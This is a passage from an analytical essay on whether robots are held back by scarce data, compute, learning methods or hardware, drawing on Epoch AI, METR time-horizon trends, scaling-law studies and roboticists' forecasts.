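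Goldberg cites the reading time without working it out, but ordinary assumptions give a similar number. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, a token is three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

15 trillion × 0.75 / 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 89,000 years

Images would add to this. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to wait that long, and he uses the figure to argue for putting robots to work early.

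### What the estimate leaves out

Many robots can collect data at once, so 10,000 robots recording for 16 hours a day would collect 100,000 years of data, or about 876 million hours, in 15 years. This estimate is optimistic, since the American robot station in the earlier example produced only 15 minutes of usable data per paid hour. At that yield, the same fleet would need 60 years, and at $322 per usable hour the data would cost about $280 billion.

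The collection rate is also growing. Generalist AI's collection of human recordings nearly doubled in five months to over 500,000 hours. Reaching 876 million hours would take about 11 more doublings, or about 11 years if the total doubled once a year. Nobody knows whether growth can continue for that long, but assuming a constant collection rate makes little sense for an industry this young.

An hour of reading and an hour of movement also contain different information. In two seconds, a camera filming a robot arm as it crosses a table may record 20 nearly identical images, while a person could read ten words. But the images show exactly where the arm and a cup on the table are, which a written description rarely does. There is no obvious way to convert hours of one into hours of the other, so it is unclear whether a robot needs 100,000 years of data, or a thousandth as much, to become as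 capable with objects as a language model is with text.

Finally, robots don't have to learn everything from robot data. Most robot foundation models start from a vision-language model that has already learned what a kettle looks like and what "on the left" means. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, describes Lumo-1, a model built this way. The tests used instructions that did not appear in Lumo-1's robot data, such as moving "the animal that eats bamboo" to a box. Its earlier training on images and text helped it follow many of them.

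When Astribot added training on data from several kinds of robot, Lumo-1 became better at handling an object once it had chosen the right one. In unfamiliar places, its success rate at this rose from 87% to 93%.

### Chris Paxton's fleet of 1,000 robots

The roboticist Chris Paxton made a more optimistic estimate in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* His target is 2 trillion useful tokens, the amount of text used to train the language model Llama 2. He assumes that a robot records ten images a second, and he counts each image as only one token because most of its content is repetitive. At that rate, one robot would need to record continuously for about 6,300 years. Paxton multiplies this by ten to allow for downtime and useless data, and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years.

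A fleet of 1,000 robots brings this down to 70 years. Paxton then assumes that developers can add ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data. He divides by ten twice and gets 0.7 years.

The last step, dividing by 100, is optimistic because it assumes that each source makes the others more valuable. If the three sources simply add up, one year of robot data plus ten of simulation and ten of video makes 21 years of data, so Paxton should divide by 21. Paxton acknowledges that the sources may not combine as well as he assumes, especially if the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object.

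| Assumptions | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|
| Robot data only | 70 years |
| Simulation and video multiply its value (Paxton) | 8 months |
| Simulation and video add to it | 3.3 years |
| Robot data only, 100 useful tokens per image | 8 months |

The last row shows how much the estimate depends on the number of useful tokens in each image. A model typically turns each image into hundreds of tokens, and Paxton assumes that nearly all of them are useless. If 100 tokens per image were useful, the fleet would finish in eight months without any simulation or video.

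Paxton's calculation shows that a large company could collect as many tokens as an early language model used, but not that this amount would be enough or necessary. He assumes that the robots do a wide range of tasks in many different places, and he thinks neither laboratories nor factories offer enough variety.

### Robot models use about 1% of frontier compute

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that developers had tested on real robots handling objects, and fitted a trend to the 14 that had ranked among the five largest at their release. On 6 August 2025, that trend stood at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic), about 1% of the 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the trend for the largest AI models of any kind.

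The 1% is approximate, and Epoch's 90% range for the robot trend runs from about 0.3% to 5% of the frontier value. The trend also depends partly on two Google systems from 2022 that used a large language model to plan the robot's steps. No later robot model in the data used as much compute as those two. The largest from 2025, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, used about 0.3% as much compute as xAI's Grok 4.

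Most of the compute in these totals didn't go into training on robot data, because Epoch also counts all the training behind any vision-language model that a robot model builds on. The largest robotics-specific effort it found was NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, at about 10²³ FLOP, or less than 0.05% of the frontier trend. Epoch left out the compute used to run simulations and generate data, as well as models such as Gemini Robotics whose developers published too little for an estimate.

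Epoch argues that the gap reflects a limit on how much compute labs can usefully apply to robots, because many of the strongest robot models come from labs that train far larger models for other purposes. These labs have the chips and could use more of them for robots if it helped. Epoch suggests that scarce data and hardware constraints may both be responsible. It bases its case for scarce data on correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary, and the compute figures are not independent evidence for it.

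A rough calculation supports Epoch's reading. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token. If a robot records ten images a second and each becomes 300 tokens, 10,000 hours of recordings contain about 108 billion tokens. A model with 3 billion parameters needs 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for one pass through them. It would need over 100,000 passes to use as much compute as training a frontier model takes, and a model with 500 billion parameters would need almost 700.

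Repeating data that often is nearly useless. *Mind to Hand* uses a formula from language-model research for how much repeated data is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of repetitions, and R* is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. D′ can't exceed U × (1 + R*), however often the training program repeats the data. If R* were 15, 10,000 hours of recordings would be worth at most 160,000 hours of fresh ones. The formula closely predicted Lumo-1's error on held-out recordings, though Astribot didn't use it to predict task success.

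Another reason to keep robot models small is that a robot needs new commands several times a second, and a very large model may respond too slowly or need more processors than the robot can carry. Even with unlimited data, some developers would therefore choose smaller models, which take less compute to train.

### Larger robot models since August 2025

Robot datasets have grown a lot since Epoch's comparison, but training on them still takes little compute by frontier standards. Lumo-1 has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 407 billion tokens after its initial pretraining, which works out to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Training a 5-billion-parameter model for one pass over the 100,000 hours of data used in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, assuming 300 tokens per image. Both estimates are below the figure for GR00T N1.5.

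The biggest change is in the models that developers build on. *ScaleVLA* (2026) connects a vision-language model of 552 billion parameters to a smaller network that produces the robot's movements. If the large model used all its parameters for every token and had trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over a fifth of the frontier trend in August 2025. If it used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, as some large models do, the share would be about 2%. Some robot models have therefore probably passed Epoch's 1%, at least by the standard of August 2025, but they did so because developers built them on models already trained on other data.

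This borrowing seems to help. Across four simulated benchmarks, performance rose with the size of the vision-language model, and on a real robot the largest version inserted a charger more reliably than one with 2 billion parameters. Larger models helped most when robot data was scarce, conditions changed or contact had to be precise. More compute can therefore partly make up for a lack of robot data.

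### How much does more data help?

A scaling law describes how performance changes with the amount of data, the size of the model or the compute. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that measured this. To each experiment with at least three data points, they fitted a curve of the form

failure rate = (A/D)^α + E

where D is the number of demonstrations or episodes, and A and E are constants. A larger α means that failures fall faster as data grows. If E is zero, halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. The median α was 0.217, so halving the failure rate takes about 24 times as much data.

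Robots improved much faster on tasks they had trained on than on unfamiliar ones. The table applies the average α for each group to a robot that fails 30% of the time, the typical failure rate at the top of these experiments.

| Tasks | α | Data to halve failures | Data to go from 30% failures to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.389 | 6 times | 6,300 times |
| All (median) | 0.217 | 24 times | 6.4 million times |
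| Unfamiliar | 0.155 | 88 times | 3.4 billion times |

If these curves held, even closing Goldberg's gap wouldn't make robots reliable. Going from 10,000 hours of data to 876 million would only cut failures on unfamiliar tasks from 30% to about 5%. A robot that fails at one new task in 20 would still need a lot of supervision.

But the curves are too uncertain to use for a forecast. The typical experiment covered only a tenfold range of data, and the last column extrapolates far beyond that. Many experiments had only three data points. A curve with three adjustable constants can often pass through three points exactly, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape. Sartor and Thompson also focused on values of α between 0 and 1, which excludes experiments in which more data made no difference or made things worse.

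Newer experiments use much more data and mostly show steady improvement:

- *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success kept rising as real robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off.
- Xiaomi trained on increasing shares of about 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings. The error in predicted movements fell each time, and adding data helped more than using a larger model.
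- *UniWAM* covers 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data. Performance in unfamiliar conditions rose throughout. Adding an equal amount of human video made it worse with little data, but helped from 1,000 hours upwards.
- *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) covers 100 to 50,000 hours of human video. Success on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, rose by about the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in video.

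These results support the data explanation, since a robot that improves with every increase in data evidently didn't have enough before. They don't show that data is the only limit or the cheapest one to remove. The pattern in *Open-HumanWAM* also means that each gain of the same size takes more data than the last. If each tenfold increase in data adds 5 points, going from 100 to 50,000 hours adds 13.5 points, and adding another 13.5 would take a total of 25 million hours.

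### Variety instead of hours

Several results suggest that new scenes and objects help more than extra hours in familiar ones. Sartor and Thompson quote values of α from 0.446 to 0.844 for the number of objects and environments in the handheld-gripper study described earlier. At those values, halving the failure rate takes 2.3 to 4.7 times as many objects or environments, compared with 24 times as many demonstrations at the median. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different tasks and measures.

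An example shows why variety could matter this much. Suppose 1% of homes have an unusual type of tap. If a company records in ten homes, there is less than a 10% chance that its data includes one, no matter how many hours it spends in each. If it records in 500 homes, the chance is over 99%. An hour in each of 500 homes would prepare a robot for unusual taps much better than 50 hours in each of ten, though the operators would have less time in each home to record each task.

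Felix and Yanase propose training policies on the same number of samples, but varying how many people, places and objects the samples come from, then testing each policy on real robots in situations that weren't in the data. They predict that adding new contributors will help more than adding the same number of samples from existing contributors. They haven't run this test. They would benefit if they were right, because they are developing a robot for a community of contributors.

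Developers can create some variety artificially. Astribot trained one version of Lumo-1 on its original recordings and another on recordings with altered lighting, viewpoints and instructions. The second version had a lower error when the test images varied. But changing the lighting in a video doesn't teach a robot how an unfamiliar latch works.

If variety is the main shortage, Goldberg's total of 876 million hours could be too high or too low, depending on how varied the data is. A robot might need far fewer hours if nearly every one showed something new, but even a billion hours of robots packing the same boxes wouldn't prepare one to work in a kitchen.

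### Moravec's paradox

In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to build a computer that plays checkers like an adult than one that sees and moves like a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution, which has been improving perception and movement for much longer than abstract thought.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, turns this into an argument about learning methods:

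1. The brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Over the billion or so seconds before age 30, that makes 10²³ to 10²⁵.
2. The genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections, so people have to learn most of what they know. Evolution shaped the brain's structure and the way it learns.
3. Frontier AI models already train with about as much compute as the brain, or more, and with far more data. Where people still do better, the brain must have better learning methods.
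4. These methods should be best for skills that are old and important for survival, such as seeing, grasping and balancing.

On this view, robots are short of data because they learn inefficiently. Epoch's trend for robot models is already within Erdil's range for the brain. Generalist has 500,000 hours of recordings, more than twice the roughly 185,000 hours a 30-year-old has been awake, yet no robot is nearly as good as that person with unfamiliar objects. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a person also feels objects and chooses what to try next.

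*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published on computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's site, calls the paradox neither true nor useful. It mainly objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Ignoring these tasks makes it look as if whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

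According to the essay, computer vision was also a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas already existed in the 1980s, and researchers mainly lacked the use of GPUs. Robotics could improve just as suddenly. The essay also casts doubt on whether abstract reasoning is a separate, recent skill, since reasoning about the real world depends on older knowledge of how things behave.

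The sampling objection is strong against the paradox as a general law, but weaker against Erdil's narrower claim that people learn movement unusually efficiently. OpenAI's robot hand was still unreliable with a Rubik's cube after roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. But robots learned to walk, which is also an old skill, quickly once simulation gave them enough practice. Plenty of the right experience can evidently make up for poor learning methods.

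The order in which jobs are automated can't show whether data or learning methods matter more. Erdil expects software engineering to be automated before plumbing, car repair and surgery, but someone who looked only at data would expect the same, because programmers have put huge amounts of code online. A better test would keep the robot data fixed and change the learning method. If a new method greatly improved a robot's skill with unfamiliar objects, the old method would have been a large part of the problem. If several new methods barely improved that skill but more varied data did improve it, the data explanation would be stronger.

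### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argues that today's humanoids won't learn to use their hands well from video and teleoperation. People rely heavily on touch when they handle things, and most robot data leaves it out. If he is right, more recordings of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Developers would first need robot hands that can feel, and then data from those hands. His argument attributes the problem partly to the type of data rather than the amount.

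Teleoperation can separate the limits of a robot's hand from those of its policy. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot using only its cameras, the hand and sensors are good enough for that job, and any remaining failures come from the policy. If the operator also fails, more data from the same robot is unlikely to help.

The results so far suggest that both policies and hardware hold robots back. Operators can fold clothes and make sandwiches using robots that have no sense of touch, while Physical Intelligence's policies succeeded at its household tasks only about half the time, so policies could improve a lot on existing hardware. *ScaleVLA*'s improvement at inserting a charger came from a larger model, not a new hand. But operators work much more slowly through a robot than by hand, which suggests that the hardware, or the way people control it, limits speed.

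A second test would compare policies trained for the same number of hours on the same tasks, with and without touch data. If Brooks is right, touch data should help a lot with tasks such as finding a key in a pocket, and only a little with moving boxes. If policies without touch data could do as well given enough camera data, touch would be useful but not essential.

### Smaller budgets

Robotics companies may also be short of money for computing, at least for some projects. Xiaomi had over 100,000 hours of recordings but ran its data-scaling experiments on only about 20,000 because of its compute budget. Ambi Robotics used about 10% of its parcel-sorting data for the same reason. Only one of the 327 papers Sartor and Thompson studied measured how success changes with compute, so there is little evidence about what bigger compute budgets would achieve.

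Epoch's argument that labs have enough compute applies mainly to the largest ones, such as Google. Even at those labs, chips used for robotics aren't available to train or run language models that already bring in revenue. A lab could therefore leave robotics short of compute because it expects a better return elsewhere, even if more compute would help robots.

A developer could test whether data or compute is holding robots back by giving several teams the same robot data and different amounts of compute. If success rose with compute, compute budgets would be part of the problem. If it levelled off quickly and rose again only when the teams got new data, lack of data would be the constraint. *ScaleVLA* suggests that compute matters and Xiaomi's comparison suggests that data does, but neither experiment covers the full range.

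Labs can also buy data. At the earlier example's rate, a million usable hours of teleoperation would cost about $320 million, or perhaps several times that if the data were varied enough. Even the higher figure is much less than Anthropic spends on computing in half a year, so a large AI lab could afford it. No lab has announced a purchase on this scale, which may mean that labs doubt the data would be worth the price, or that they don't know how to collect such varied data quickly. If a lab bought a million hours from thousands of homes and its robots still failed in unfamiliar kitchens, a simple lack of data would no longer be a convincing explanation.

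## Forecasts for software and for physical work

Forecasts of software progress can build on a well-known trend. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled every few months since 2024. Robotics has no equally well-measured trend, so forecasts for physical work depend more on judgement. Some of these forecasts have already turned out too early and others too late.

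### Software tasks that take people a week

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calls this length the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then has the model attempt each task six times, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need, and models usually finish several times faster.

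In January 2026, METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |

By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for METR with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every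 3.6 months.

The trend is less precise than a single doubling time suggests. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. Changing the set of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

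The horizon is also much shorter at the success rates that most robots need. Ho (2025), in *Where’s my ten minute AGI?*, notes that on METR's curve, the odds of success fall roughly in proportion to the length of the task:

p / (1 − p) ≈ h / t

A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. A model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Warehouse robots already pick items with over 99% reliability, so comparing them with a 50% software horizon exaggerates the gap between software and physical work.

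The 24-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR (2026) says that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed on 99% of them, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Software work outside the benchmarks

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can check, which makes them easier than much real work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives OpenAI's figures for its own research. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably two or three hours rather than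 a week, though it is growing quickly. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models.

According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the horizon on real tasks at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam is arguing that well-known forecasts are too fast, and he adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But the adjustment raised that figure, so it doesn't create the gap.

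AI models are particularly weak at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The recent speed-up in AI progress that Epoch AI measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Graders are cheapest in those domains, so models may improve more slowly at work with expensive or unreliable graders, even if that work is done entirely on a computer.

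But AI systems now help develop their successors, which could make software progress faster than the past trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

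### What robots could do in February 2026

For Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain assessed the best robot they could find for each of 14 tasks. They left out robots that follow a script or have a human operator, which excludes most industrial robots.

| Category | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
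| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Turning and sorting parcels on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
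| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proven their value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, navigating underwater |

Three of the four tasks already in real use involve moving around rather than handling objects. A robot can be 10 cm off course as it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The exception, warehouse picking, works because a company can design the warehouse around the robot.

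Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does 6.7 hours of a person's work, or most of a shift. A robot working at a tenth of human speed does only two hours' worth, which may still be enough for a household robot that works while its owner is out.

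The bigger problem was transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that weren't in the training data. Physical Intelligence's robot could unlock a door and a lockbox with a key, but the company hadn't shown it working on any other lock. Another robot succeeded every time at inserting four types of rigid connector, taking 27 seconds for each, but no robot had tried to connect the flexible cables inside a cramped PC case.

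Laundry and tidying had the best evidence of transfer to new settings. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from around 104 homes, and the model could then tidy bedrooms in new homes, though it often needed more than one try. DYNA Robotics had the best evidence of sustained work. Its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. But towels vary little in shape, and Physical Intelligence's success rate fell from 95% on T-shirts and shorts to 75% on harder items such as jeans.

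A more recent figure is less encouraging. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, citing Stanford's AI Index. AI agents that work on computers fail roughly one attempt in three, according to the same index (Stanford HAI, 2026). The two figures come from different tests, and each average depends heavily on which tasks its test includes. Physical Intelligence's policies succeeded at about half of their household tasks, but only after the company had trained them for each one.

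The Epoch assessment covers a single point in time, so it can't show how fast robots are improving. Measuring that would require repeating the same tests over several years.

### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR looked for trends outside its own software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reuses published scores from nine benchmarks instead of running new tests. For most of them, it models the chance of success as

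p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where β measures how strongly success depends on the length of the task. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to find both h and β. For these, METR assumed that β was 0.6, the average for its own tasks. At that value, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. METR then searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

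Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take a person one minute and the other half take 16 minutes. A model with a four-minute horizon should pass 77% of the short tasks and 23% of the long ones. If the published score is 50%, METR would estimate a horizon of four minutes.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
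| Operating websites and computer programs | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

METR used a different method for driving, where the average time between failures is already a measure of reliability. If failures occur at random, a car that averages 100 miles between them has a 50% chance of driving 69 miles without one (100 × ln 2). The distance it can drive at any given success rate therefore doubles whenever the average does. Tesla's software improved about 1.5-fold a year on this measure, whereas a four-month doubling time is an eightfold improvement a year.

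METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy. Many benchmarks have no measurements of how long the tasks take humans, and some public leaderboards leave out the best models. Benchmarks also tend to be easier than real work because their designers choose tasks that are cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve models' scores with reinforcement learning. Researchers may prefer to build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon, which would make progress look faster than it is.

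In 2025, AI performance on computer-use tasks was about two years behind performance on software tasks but improving at a similar rate, which shows that a large lag doesn't have to mean slow improvement. Models lagged partly because they clicked in the wrong place. In a comment on Ho's essay, METR's Thomas Kwa predicted that economically valuable tasks would be harder than benchmarks by a constant factor, but that performance on both would improve at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower improvement on economically valuable tasks.

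For physical work, these two views give very different forecasts. Going from one-minute tasks to 40-hour tasks takes 11.2 doublings of the time horizon. That is 3.7 years if the horizon doubles every four months, but almost 19 years if it doubles every 20 months.

Driving is weak evidence for choosing the slower rate. It is the only physical domain in the study, the data cover only Tesla's software, and cars mostly have to avoid touching things. METR included no robot that handles objects, although it lists RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, as a candidate for further analysis.

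Time horizons may not suit robots. They work only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI system. METR found that the length of a video had little effect on whether AI systems could answer questions about it, and it left those results out of its main comparison. Fitting a key into a lock takes a person a few seconds, but it is harder for a robot than an hour of moving boxes. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, rather than as one long task. By that rule, the robot that made espresso for 13 hours was repeating a task of a few minutes.

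### How growth in data could set the pace

A simple model can connect the cost of robot data to the speed of progress. It uses the scaling law from the previous section with E set to zero, so α alone determines how quickly failures fall as data grows. If data grows by a factor of g each year, the failure rate after T years is g^(−αT) times its starting value. Setting this to one half gives

T = ln 2 / (α × ln g)

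If α is 0.2, close to the median that Sartor and Thompson found in robotics experiments, failures halve every 3.2 years when data triples each year, and every 1.5 years when it grows tenfold each year. At its recent pace, Generalist AI's collection of human recordings would grow 4.4-fold a year, which would halve failures every 2.3 years.

Fast growth soon becomes expensive. The table starts with a robot that fails 30% of the time after training on 10,000 hours of data. It uses the price given earlier, $322 per usable hour of teleoperation.

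| | Data triples each year | Data grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halve failures | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Failure rate after 3 years | 15.5% | 7.5% |
| Total cost of data by then | $87 million | $3.2 billion |
| Failure rate after 5 years | 10% | 3% |
| Total cost of data by then | $780 million | $320 billion |

No robotics company could afford the last figure. Tenfold growth can continue for five years only if data becomes far cheaper, for example if robots collect it while doing paid work. A developer that relies on teleoperation would probably have to slow down after about three years, when its robot would still fail once in every 13 attempts.

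The model could easily be wrong. It assumes that new data is as useful as old data, which is true only if the new data is just as varied. It also assumes that failures can keep falling without limit. If 5% of attempts failed because the robot's hand couldn't feel what it was holding, no amount of data from that hand would bring failures below 5%. Progress could also be faster than the model predicts. If better training methods doubled the value of every hour of data each year, a company that tripled its data each year would halve failures every 1.9 years instead of every 3.2.

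Progress in software shows how much factors other than data can matter. If a model's horizon doubles whenever its failure rate halves, doubling the horizon every four months through data alone would take about 33,000 times as much data each year at an α of 0.2. AI labs obviously didn't increase their data that much. They also had larger models, better training methods and much more computing power, and reinforcement learning may improve with practice at a different rate. Robotics could likewise progress faster than the data model predicts, because the model assumes that developers mostly just collect more of the same kind of data.

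A steady fall in the failure rate may also lead to a sudden change in use. A home robot that fails at 10% of its jobs may sell little better than one that fails at 30%, because someone still has to watch it. Sales could rise quickly once the failure rate drops below perhaps 1%. Someone who tracked only the number of robots in homes would see almost no progress for years and then a rapid change.

### Forecasts that leave out physical work

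Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) don't cover physical jobs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could meet this definition even if robots still couldn't clean a kitchen. The median expert expected such AI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

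The time-horizon forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario is narrower still. According to Ho, it is for a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. By some measures, only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software work is a small share of those. A forecast of when AI will automate programming is therefore weak evidence of when it will automate most work, unless the forecaster also explains how better software would lead to better robots.

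The difference is clearer in surveys that ask about particular jobs. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be better than people at various tasks. The typical answers were 2026 for writing a high-school essay, 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for shop work and 2053 for surgery. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by around 2022.

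The essay forecast was too late, since chatbots could write passable essays by 2023. The laundry forecast was too early. In February 2026, the robots that Physical Intelligence and Figure had shown were still about five times slower than a person at folding simple items. DYNA's robots reached roughly 60% of human speed, but only with napkins. In these two cases experts underestimated software and overestimated robots, but two forecasts are too few to show that they always do.

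### Roboticists' predictions

A more recent forecast about robots was too pessimistic. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

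Holson had assumed that several of the challenges would need force sensors. Physical Intelligence used only cameras, including some on the robot's wrists, which can show how an object bends when the robot presses on it. After seeing the results, Holson cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

He didn't cut it further because a robot that succeeds in a video isn't yet a reliable product. It might fail with a different sock, table or lighting, and he thinks each step towards more general skills takes about ten times as much data. In the simple model, ten times as much data cuts failures by only 37%. Waymo's cars took about 11 years to get from first tests to a public driverless service, though a laundry robot could take less time because it doesn't have to be nearly as safe.

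Sergey Levine, who worked on Google's early grasping robots and later co-founded Physical Intelligence, is more optimistic. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median estimate of about five years, or around 2030, for robots that could run a household by themselves. He has a commercial interest in robots arriving soon, but he knows more than most forecasters about what current robot control policies can do.

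Rodney Brooks is more sceptical. In January 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and he hoped to see them by 2040. Levine and Brooks could both be right if robots manage housework with simple grippers and wrist cameras. Holson's challenges suggest that robots can do more tasks this way than he expected.

Neither prediction is due yet, but Levine's should become easier to judge well before 2030. If he is right, robots should soon be able to do several kinds of housework in homes where nobody has collected data, without separate training for each task. The RoboColosseum results fall far short of this, with success rates of at most 13% in varied settings.

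## Whether better software AI could speed up robotics

The data model in the previous section assumes that robots improve mainly because developers collect more robot data. Amelia Michael questions this in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published in August. She argues that a general-purpose AI model could become good enough to improve robots quickly without much new robot data. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which controls robots far better than earlier language models do, though very slowly. Even a perfect control policy would not solve the problem of building the robots.

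### The leapfrog argument

By "frontier models", Michael means the most capable general-purpose language and multimodal models. Her argument runs like this:

1. Robotics currently gains little from each new frontier model. Many robot policies contain a vision-language model that reads the instruction and identifies objects, but it is usually a small one. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses one with 3 billion parameters, and the humanoid maker Figure uses one with 7 billion. Once the model can find the cup, a better one doesn't necessarily help the robot pick it up.
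2. A sufficiently capable frontier model could help in other ways. It could control the robot directly, or make the larger decisions and leave fast movements to a robot policy. It could also build more accurate simulators, work out robot actions from existing video, or invent better training methods.
3. None of these necessarily requires much new data from real robots.
4. Robots could therefore improve suddenly, and forecasts that extrapolate from robot data could be too slow.

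Step 1 is a little too strong. In the *ScaleVLA* experiments described earlier, a larger vision-language model made a robot more reliable at inserting a charger, which depends on precise contact as well as recognising objects.

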